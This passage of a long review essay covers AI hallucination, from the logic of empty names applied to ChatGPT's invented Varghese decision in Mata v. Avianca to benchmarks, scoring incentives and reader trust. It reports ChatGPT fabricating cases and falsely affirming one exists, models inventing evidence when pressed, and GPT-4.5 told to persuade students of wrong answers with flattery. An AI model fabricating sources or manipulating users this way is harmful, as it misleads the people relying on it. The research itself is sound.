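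The way people respond to such mistakes supports Strawson. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter asking Mary, "How old is the king of France?" A cooperative Mary would interrupt to say that France has no king. The answers "65" and "He isn't 65" would be equally misleading.

Russell replied in 1957 by imagining a country that bars from public office anyone who thinks it false that the ruler of the universe is wise. An atheist who claimed to be eligible because the sentence lacked a truth value, and so was not false, would seem rather shifty. A lawyer who defended the claims about *Varghese* in the same way would seem no less shifty. Even on Strawson's view the brief was not true, and LoDuca had declared under penalty of perjury that it was "true and correct".

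Strawson later accepted that whether a sentence mentioning a nonexistent person counts as false can depend on the sentence's topic. "The King of France visited the exhibition yesterday" seems plainly false if the topic is the exhibition, because no King of France was among the visitors. Similarly, the grammatical subject of LoDuca's sentence was the Eleventh Circuit, a real court, and *Varghese* is not among its decisions.

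Free logic drops standard logic's assumption that every name refers to something. In standard logic, "*Varghese* held that p" entails that something held that p, but in free logic the inference also needs the premise that *Varghese* exists. Schwartz in effect supplied that premise without checking it, and testified that he had thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere". Free logic can represent this mistake without turning names into descriptions, but its versions treat empty names differently. Negative free logic makes every simple sentence with an empty name false, neutral free logic gives such sentences no truth value, and positive free logic lets some of them be true, such as "*Varghese* is *Varghese*". Choosing between these versions requires reasons from outside free logic.

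Alexius Meinong held that an object can have properties without existing. The golden mountain is golden, although it does not exist. If the invented decision has the properties the text gives it, then *Varghese* did hold that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, and the sentence is true. This would explain how people can discuss the decision in detail. Castel names its supposed author, Judge Adalberto Jordan, and naming a judge from another of ChatGPT's invented decisions would be a mistake.

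But Meinong's account makes LoDuca's sentence true, which is hard to accept. Russell also objected that if objects have whatever properties we describe them as having, then the existing golden mountain exists. Later followers of Meinong avoid this by restricting which properties a description can confer. The talk about Judge Jordan has a simpler explanation. The sentence "In the text that ChatGPT produced, Judge Jordan wrote the decision" is true, and it is about a text that exists. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses another invented decision, *Matter of Bourguignon*, and also tends to side with Russell. Such a citation can take up a court's time even if there is no nonexistent object for it to name.

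| Analysis | "In *Varghese*, the court held that p" | "*Varghese* exists" |
|---|---|---|
| **Russell** | False | False |
| **Strawson** | Neither true nor false | False |
| **Negative free logic** | False | False |
| **Neutral free logic** | Neither true nor false | False |
| **Positive free logic** | Depends on the version | False |
| **Meinong** | True | False |

A citation of an invented source seems best described as false. People usually presuppose what they expect their listeners to accept already, but a lawyer cites a decision to give the judge a reason the judge may not have known about, so the decision's existence is part of what the lawyer is asserting. Strawson's verdict, that the claim is neither true nor false, fits better when an invented person is mentioned only in passing.

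The choice can affect whether a study counts a model's sentence about an invented city as false. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies statements about fictional cities as neither true nor false, but Liu and colleagues scored the claim about the capital of the fictional Freedonia as false.

The analyses in the table all agree that a direct claim that an invented source exists is false. ChatGPT made such a claim when Schwartz eventually asked it whether *Varghese* was a real case, replying that the case "does indeed exist".

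### The three parts of a cited claim

A claim that p, with a citation to a source s, combines three claims: that p is true, that s exists, and that s says p. If s does not exist, the third claim also fails, except on Meinong's account and perhaps in some positive free logics. The absence of s does not settle whether p is true.

The passage that LoDuca quoted from *Varghese* states that a bankruptcy petition suspends proceedings against the debtor. This is true under section 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code, even though *Varghese* does not exist and therefore contains no such statement. A reader who learns that the case was invented loses one reason to believe the statement but still has a good one, because the passage also cites section 362(a).

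The court rejected the claim that the bankruptcy paused the deadline, but the invention did not settle that either. It showed only that *Varghese* was no reason to accept the claim. Castel (2023) decided whether the claim was right in a separate order the same day, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, relying on real decisions. An appeals court had treated the two-year limit in an earlier treaty as a condition for having a claim at all, and courts often refuse to pause such a limit. In the Eastern District of New York's *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014), a passenger had argued that American Airlines' bankruptcy extended the time for suing under the Montreal Convention, and lost. Castel found that reasoning persuasive and dismissed Mata's suit. If ChatGPT had instead invented a decision holding that bankruptcy does not pause the deadline, it would have attached a nonexistent source to a claim that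 the court accepted.

A source can also exist without saying p. The invented opinion cites *Kaiser Steel Corp. v. W. S. Ranch Co.*, a real Supreme Court decision, on how bankruptcy affects deadlines, but that decision does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. All three parts can also be true. LoDuca's brief cited *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, a real decision, on how courts should treat a complaint's factual allegations, and Castel accepted that it supported the point.

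Separating p from its source is harder in law than in medicine, because courts partly make the law they state, whereas a medical study cannot make its findings true by reporting them. If the Eleventh Circuit had really decided *Varghese* as ChatGPT described, its decision would have made p the law in the states under that court. But only a real decision can make law, so the invented one has no effect on whether p is true.

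Different parts of an invented citation can also refer to different cases, or to none. No real case matches the name *Varghese*, but the volume and page number that ChatGPT gave belong to *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of another appeals court, and the docket number belongs to a case brought by George Cornea. If a reader identified the source by the page number alone, the claim would be about a real decision, and Strawson could agree that it was false in the ordinary way.

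### Claims that almost nothing could refute

LoDuca also wrote that courts "have routinely held" that the Montreal Convention does not override state law, without at that point naming any. Avianca's lawyers could search for *Varghese* and report that they had not found it, but they could not do the same for unnamed courts. Castel answered by quoting a real appeals court decision, which stated that courts "have consistently held" the opposite. That is strong evidence against LoDuca's claim, but someone determined to defend it could collect a few favourable decisions and argue about how many "routinely" requires.

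A few changes can make a claim almost impossible to refute. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether valerian tea helps people sleep. Here are four possible answers, all made up for illustration:

1. "In a 2019 trial, 80 adults who drank valerian tea fell asleep 15 minutes sooner than 80 who drank a placebo."
2. "Studies suggest that valerian tea helps people fall asleep sooner."
3. "Valerian tea gives people better sleep."
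4. "Valerian tea may help some people sleep better."

Anyone can look for the trial in the first answer and, if it exists, check its numbers. The second answer names no study. A few suitable studies anywhere would make it true, and a search that finds none doesn't rule out that they exist elsewhere. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that one example can establish a claim that something exists, but no limited search can refute it.

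The third answer leaves out the comparison. Sleep could be better than without tea, than with camomile tea or than last week, and each reading gives a different proposition. If a trial refutes one of them, a defender can say that the answer meant another. The fourth answer is compatible with almost any result, because some participants might have slept better even if the trial found no average benefit, or even harm.

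The fourth answer does have truth conditions and is probably true. It may even have warrant, because a claim that rules out so little needs little evidence. But readers may take it as a reason to buy the tea, which would require a much stronger claim.

Not every hedge has this effect. Unlike "may", a number makes a hedge testable over many cases. "There is a 70 per cent chance that your package arrives on Tuesday" is compatible with the package arriving on Thursday, but if an assistant made that forecast for a thousand packages and only half arrived on time, its forecasts would be badly wrong.

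A model that stopped inventing titles and wrote "studies suggest" instead would fabricate fewer sources, but its unsupported claims could become harder to catch.

### Questions with false presuppositions

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline, and the answer cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law in support" and later to "show me more cases". These requests presupposed that such cases existed, and ChatGPT made up cases in response.

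Several research groups have tested whether models challenge false presuppositions. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 questions in German that placed politicians at rival parties' conferences. One question was whether the far-right AfD resented that its co-chair Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. They put each question to three models three times and judged the answers by hand. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84 per cent of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 16 per cent and Mistral-7B in 2 per cent. The scenarios were deliberately implausible, so people who follow German politics would probably have recognised most of them as false.

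Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, tested invented subjects on a much larger scale. They made 62,411 names and technical terms by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was found or took place. Another model classified the answers, and they counted any that did not abstain as hallucinations.

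Six widely used open models hallucinated in an average of 16.2 per cent of answers when asked whether something existed, and 33.4 per cent when asked what it meant. The gap was larger for the more recent Gemini 3.6 Flash, which on a subset of invented terms hallucinated in 6 per cent of answers about existence and 42 per cent of answers about meaning. So a model may deny that a thing exists when asked directly, but still describe it when a question assumes that it exists.

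The figures for questions about meaning probably overstate the problem, because a phrase can have a meaning without naming anything, as "the present King of France" does. One of the benchmark's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" is a reasonable explanation of the phrase even if no doctor has used it. If a model says it is guessing from the parts of a term, Jung and Gonen count the answer as abstention, but a model that gave the same explanation without calling it a guess could fail. Questions about places avoid this difficulty. When Jung and Gonen asked for the location of the invented "Delta Air train crash", Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York.

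Jung and Gonen checked 64 answers in which a model abstained and found that 11 still contained other false claims or invented things. They also noticed that chatbots that search the web first often avoid the mistake, probably because the search finds nothing.

Models challenge false claims less often when the user presses harder. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 true and false claims into requests at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence. They compared models with and without reasoning, the intermediate text a model generates before it answers. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest level.

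Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported false claims. About 12 per cent contained fabricated evidence, and in almost all of those the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. Schwartz's requests for case law were much like those users' requests.

Some models are far better than others at the related task of rejecting nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares models, reports results for 100 such questions that use real technical terms. Across 88 model configurations, the share of answers that clearly rejected the question ranged from 2 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest and GPT-5.4 reached 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, which may have helped it, though one judge is unlikely to account for a gap this large. Because these questions are incoherent, the results may not apply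 to sensible questions about things that don't exist.

A model can also pass such tests by rejecting too much. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods that make a model look for false presuppositions before it answers. Methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones. On one set of questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. Wang and colleagues found that the checking step often rejected whatever it could not verify, treating unsupported claims as false.

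To estimate the effect on ordinary use, Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13. So they calculated a model's overall score as 0.13 × F + 0.87 × T, where F is its average score on questions with false presuppositions and T its average on the rest. By this measure, answering without checking scored higher than every method of checking. But the formula counts a needless correction as just as serious as an endorsed falsehood, which is not always right. For example, if ChatGPT had wrongly doubted a real decision, Schwartz would have lost a few minutes looking it up.

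## Why do language models make claims they have no grounds for?

Language models make ungrounded claims for two main reasons. Pretraining teaches them to produce probable text, and a probable sentence can be false. Later training and testing often reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Researchers have also begun to trace what inside the network makes a model answer or decline, and how this goes wrong.

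### Probable text and true text

Truth affects pretraining only indirectly, because people write many true sentences more often than their false alternatives. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) argues that the truth of a sentence can therefore vary while the model stays the same. If two worlds had identical training text but Donald Trump won the 2020 American presidential election in only one of them, training would produce the same model in both. If that model's most probable sentence named Trump as the winner, the sentence would be true in one world and false in the other.

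Removing every falsehood from the training text would not stop a model from making unsupported claims. A model can compose new sentences that closely resemble true ones but differ in meaning. For example, it could write "Einstein was born on 15 March" even if the training text gives the correct date, 14 March. Bouyamourn proposes discarding any output that does not paraphrase a claim for which the system has evidence.

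This argument shows that pretraining cannot guarantee truth, but not how often a model will go wrong. Text usually carries a lot of information about the world. For example, if Trump had won in 2020, the newspapers would have been very different, and so would a model trained on them. The risk is greatest for facts that people rarely write down.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, estimate how often a pretrained model should produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They first turn the model into a judge of other texts. Half of the texts it judges come from the training distribution, and are therefore valid, while the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Let |V|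 be the number of valid texts, err the probability that the model generates a falsehood, and errᵢᵢᵥ the judge's error rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Kalai and colleagues prove that:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts the judge accepts and the total the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down. If the judge is wrong about 10 per cent of texts, there are 100 plausible falsehoods for every valid text, and δ is zero, the model generates a falsehood at least 19 per cent of the time.

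The factor of two comes from the two ways the judge can fail. If it accepts a falsehood, the model must give that falsehood a probability above 1/|E|. The test presents it with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model generates it more than twice as often as the test presents it. If the judge rejects a valid text, the model has given that text too little probability. But a calibrated model gives the rejected texts as much total probability as the training distribution does. Most of the rejected texts are falsehoods, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

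Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. They estimate how many of these facts are missing from a model's training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting has about a 20 per cent chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20 per cent of further such statements will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A model that imitates its training text will give dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

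For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the exact bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability. With sr = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, it is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the model should give a false date at least 18 per cent of the time. With a million examples the guaranteed rate falls to about 8 per cent, and with ten thousand the bound is uninformative.

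The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once in the training text, so its errors need not be about those. The number of birthdays that appeared once only indicates how many others are missing. Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a model that imitates the text will still give dates about as often as the text does.

The theorem explains invented birthdays better than it explains *Varghese*, the court decision that ChatGPT made up. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, observes that publications usually get many mentions, on websites, in CVs and in other publications. The theorem's lower bound on invented references is therefore low, although these have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point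 out that this is not a contradiction, since a lower bound sets only a minimum. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Poor representation also explains why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", since models receive such a word as tokens like D, EEP, SEE and K, not as eight separate letters. A related model that spelled the word out letter by letter counted correctly.

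The bound applies only to false statements, so it leaves out guesses that happen to be true. These are rare when a model guesses birthdays, but they would make up half of the guesses on a question with two equally likely answers.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Posttraining corrects many of these errors, but it can also put pressure on models to agree with people. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people who rate answers tend to prefer ones that agree with them. Kalai and colleagues focus on benchmarks, and found that nine of the ten they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and models partly by their scores on popular benchmarks.

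If a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than abstaining earns.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then:

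p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as two.) If the model is 40 per cent confident, the expected score from answering is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points, so it should abstain and score zero.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 40% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
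|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **0.5** | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| **0.75** | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| **0.9** | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing errors is an old idea, used in some school examinations. The new part is telling the model about the penalty and building it into the main benchmarks, so that the model can guess when the scoring favors it and abstain otherwise. A lucky guess still earns a full point. The penalty makes guessing a losing strategy over many questions, but it doesn't identify any particular answer as a guess.

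In an experiment on GPT-5, Kalai and colleagues showed how accuracy scores can discourage a useful fix. They had the model answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Its error rate fell from 44 to 14 per cent, but its accuracy also fell, from 49 to 42 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the same method raised the model's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

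### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

A model that guesses has failed to decline, and researchers have looked for that failure inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying features, which are patterns of network activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and tracing how they influence one another. They were surprised to find that the model declines by default. A circuit that makes it say it has too little information to answer is active unless something suppresses it.

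When a question mentions the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress the default refusal, so Claude answers. Claude declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name unknown to the model, because the default remains active. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during a question about Batkin, Claude quite consistently answered that he plays chess.

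The same failure can occur without any intervention. If a model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the known-entity features may still suppress the default. The model then produces a plausible answer that readers can't distinguish by its wording from an answer about Michael Jordan. This could happen with a question about Kalai's birthday, because Kalai's name is on many papers that are unlikely to mention the date. But Anthropic did not trace that example, and its method captures only a fraction of the network's computation even on short prompts.

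Javier Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma models in 2024. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the chat model refuse to answer questions about famous ones, while strengthening the feature for known entities made it invent details about unknown ones. They had found these features in the version of the model that had only been pretrained, which suggests that posttraining connected refusal to a distinction the network had already learned.

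Recognising a name does not help a model when the name is familiar but the question has no answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten open models questions that nobody can answer definitively and questions about documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before each reply began, they compared the model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention. The higher score predicted whether the model answered or abstained in 97.6 per cent of cases. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent.

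Nguyen and colleagues traced the difference to a small part of each network, typically about 5 per cent of its components. Components in earlier layers build up a tendency to answer. Others in later layers push towards abstention, but often too weakly to reverse that tendency. Claude declines to answer by default, but recognition suppresses this. The two studies used different models and questions, so their findings need not conflict.

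Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control rather than of knowledge, because the networks contain signals that a question is unanswerable. That is true on average, since the scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance. But the signal may have been absent in some of the cases where a model answered anyway.

### Guessing and abstention in current models

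SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which wrong answers and abstentions are counted separately. Kalai and colleagues ran it on four leading models in February 2026, without mentioning any penalty for errors. They report accuracy and a score that subtracts one point for each error. The other figures below are calculated from these by subtraction.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Share of questions not answered correctly on which it guessed |
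|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| **GPT-5** | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| **Grok 4** | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro made the fewest errors because it answered the most questions correctly, although it almost never abstained on the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last by accuracy, but it declined to answer about half of the questions it did not get right, and the answers it did give were right about as often as those of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

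Greater knowledge has not stopped language models from guessing. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had a record accuracy of 57 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis, but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate, like the last column of the table, excludes the questions that GPT-5.5 got right. The model gave wrong answers to a little under 40 per cent of all questions.

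Two smaller OpenAI models abstain at very different rates. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of questions correctly and 76.8 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 2.6 per cent. The newer GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered almost every question. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so only about one in ten of the additional answers was right, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it had given without that instruction. It had therefore abstained mostly on questions it was likely to get wrong.

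### Objections to Kalai and colleagues' account

Whether hallucination is inevitable, as some researchers think, depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, who count any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, that no language model can be correct on every possible input. In reply, Kalai and colleagues, who count only plausible falsehoods, argue that a system with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues' own theorem makes errors unavoidable only for models that remain calibrated to their training text, and posttraining can change that calibration.

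Kalai and colleagues argue that web search won't eliminate the problem. Searches won't find answers to some questions, and accuracy scores will still reward guessing on those.

It is harder to tell how much of the guessing is due to incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing information and a reward for answering, but do not measure their effects separately. The blog post *Paper close reading* asks why leading models hallucinate less than they used to if developers optimise them for benchmarks that reward guessing. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they did not know Kalai's birthday, while DeepSeek's chatbot still invented one. The post also suggests that graders may accept plausible falsehoods, in which case training would reward false answers even when the model had the right one.

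Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scores slow the decline in hallucination, and they acknowledge that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers. But their experiment did not retrain any model under the new scoring. It showed that the scoring would favour a method that reduces errors, but not that developers would adopt it. Stating the penalty was also not enough on its own. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

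*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the first paper, argues that a model can recognise its limits without having learned much else. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer a question in Māori with "I don't know". The summary adds that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that models can tell their errors from their right answers well enough to abstain without withholding many correct ones. They reply, in effect, that calibration is not sufficient. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

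They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25 per cent to estimate how many right answers a model would withhold if it abstained to avoid errors. The model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to published results for real models. To reduce its error rate to 5 per cent, it had to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. At 0.85, the top of the range they found for realistic factual questions, it still had to withhold about 28 per cent.

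GPT-5-mini's results suggest that a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well, though GPT-5-mini too withheld some right answers. Better scoring could encourage models to use whatever ability they have to do this, but it cannot give them evidence they lack. Yona and colleagues would rather have models hedge uncertain answers than withhold them, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer again. Such hedges would expose many guesses, but a model can also repeat the same invention every time, and consistency alone does not give it grounds for the claim.

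## How do ungrounded claims come to look like knowledge?

People usually can't see what a chatbot's answer is based on, so they judge it by its wording. This works fairly well with human authors. A clerk who writes "Your package left the depot at 6:42 this morning and will arrive on Tuesday between 10 and 12" has almost certainly looked at a record, because few clerks would make up such details. But a language model can write the same sentence without having checked any record.

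### Signs of knowledge and how models produce them

People tend to believe confident speakers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) cites a mock-trial study in which jurors found more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. In a later study, people discounted a witness's misplaced confidence only with experience.

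A model can word an answer confidently when it assigns that answer a low probability. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling points out that even a well-calibrated model misleads readers if it words every answer as "The answer is X", because readers never see its probabilities.

*Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that the models' explanations expressed slightly less certainty than the human ones. But cautious wording can disappear when models rewrite each other's text. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after a long chain of AI rewriting. Readers found the rewritten versions more credible, whether the original was cautious or assertive, although the evidence was the same. The rewriting had less effect on what they intended to do.

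Precise figures usually come from a measurement. The model that gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM had no access to a clock, and presumably included the minutes because people usually do. "About four" would have looked less informed, but the model had no better basis for the exact time.

People normally need years of study to acquire technical vocabulary, but a model learns it from the papers in its training text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) collected readers' comments on research abstracts, and one complaint about those written by a model was "Empty Technicality", meaning technical terms that masked a lack of substance. Readers preferred abstracts that a model had only edited.

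A model can choose an answer first and then write an orderly explanation that seems to show how it reached that answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had GPT-3.5 pick an answer to a physics question and then asked it separately to explain that answer. In the question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. Asked for a short explanation that sounded sure, it wrote that velocity is conserved in collisions, when in fact momentum is. Asked to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, although they were stuck together. The answer was the same both times, so neither explanation can be a reliable account of how the model chose it.

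A single finished answer suggests that somebody has compared the sources and settled their disagreements. As Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out, a search engine leaves that work to the reader, whereas a chatbot merges everything into one text. In DeVilling's example, a student asks what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations. The model assigns a 40 per cent probability to invasions by the "Sea Peoples", 30 per cent to climate change and the rest to other theories. It answers that the Sea Peoples caused the collapse, and the student never learns that historians disagree.

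### How well readers judge a model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches its readers. They showed 122 people answers with ordinary explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models' internal probabilities scored between 75 and 78 per cent, but the readers' estimates scored only 59 or 60. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

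In a second experiment, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were much more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in longer explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than in a bare statement of about nine words. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, a task on which they scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with bare statements.

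Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording reflects its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In these cases, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

The exact size of the overestimate may not apply to current chatbots. The models are old, and the researchers chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. Only 50 to 63 per cent of the answers were right, so people used to better performance would have overestimated them, but this does not explain why readers were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

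### What explanations add

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional model (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not planned which ones would, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

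*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation. High school graduates judged whether answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracy rates reported in the paper.

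| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 61% | 53% |
| **Argument for the answer** | 75% | 58% |
| **Full reasoning text** | 76% | 55% |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 65% | 52% |
| **Arguments for and against** | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their data support "persuasive" better than "not informative". A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only five, so it seems to have carried some information. They also write that these explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47 per cent. Showing arguments on both sides gave the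 best result, though with about 100 wrong answers per group, small differences could easily be due to chance.

An AI assistant can be more persuasive when it discusses a claim than when it only asserts it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions, then picked the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. They instructed GPT-4.5 to persuade the student of a wrong answer to it. Among students who saw only a message presenting the wrong answer as "the correct answer", 17 per cent changed their minds. Among those who could discuss the question with the assistant, 42 per cent did. The assistant used both arguments and flattery in these conversations, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing students' minds.

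### Trust without feedback

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from experience which assistants deserve their trust. They had 128 students discuss five questions with an assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four, but nobody told the students which answers were right. On the fifth, it disagreed with the student's original answer. The assistant that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent.

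When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95 and 61 per cent. Feedback helped, but most students still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row.

These results call for some caution. The fifth question was one each student had been unsure about, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. An ordinary chatbot also isn't instructed to defend a wrong answer. On the first question, which students had answered confidently, the assistant was more persuasive when it was right, persuading 84 per cent of those it disagreed with, compared with 57 per cent when it was wrong. This difference disappeared on questions where students had little confidence in their own answer, and people often consult chatbots about such questions.

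General warnings may not help much. Jones and colleagues had told students that the advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied people seeking health information and found that explaining how language models work did not significantly change their trust in the models or their confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

### Epistemia

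Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the name "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. The reader feels that they know something without having weighed any evidence. Epistemia can occur even when every answer is accurate, if users accept the answers because they sound right.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute this condition to the architecture of language models. They divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with a stage of text generation. People start from perception and social contact, while a model starts from text. At the other six stages, people and models differ in how they parse a situation, draw on experience, pursue goals, reason about causes, monitor uncertainty and apply values.

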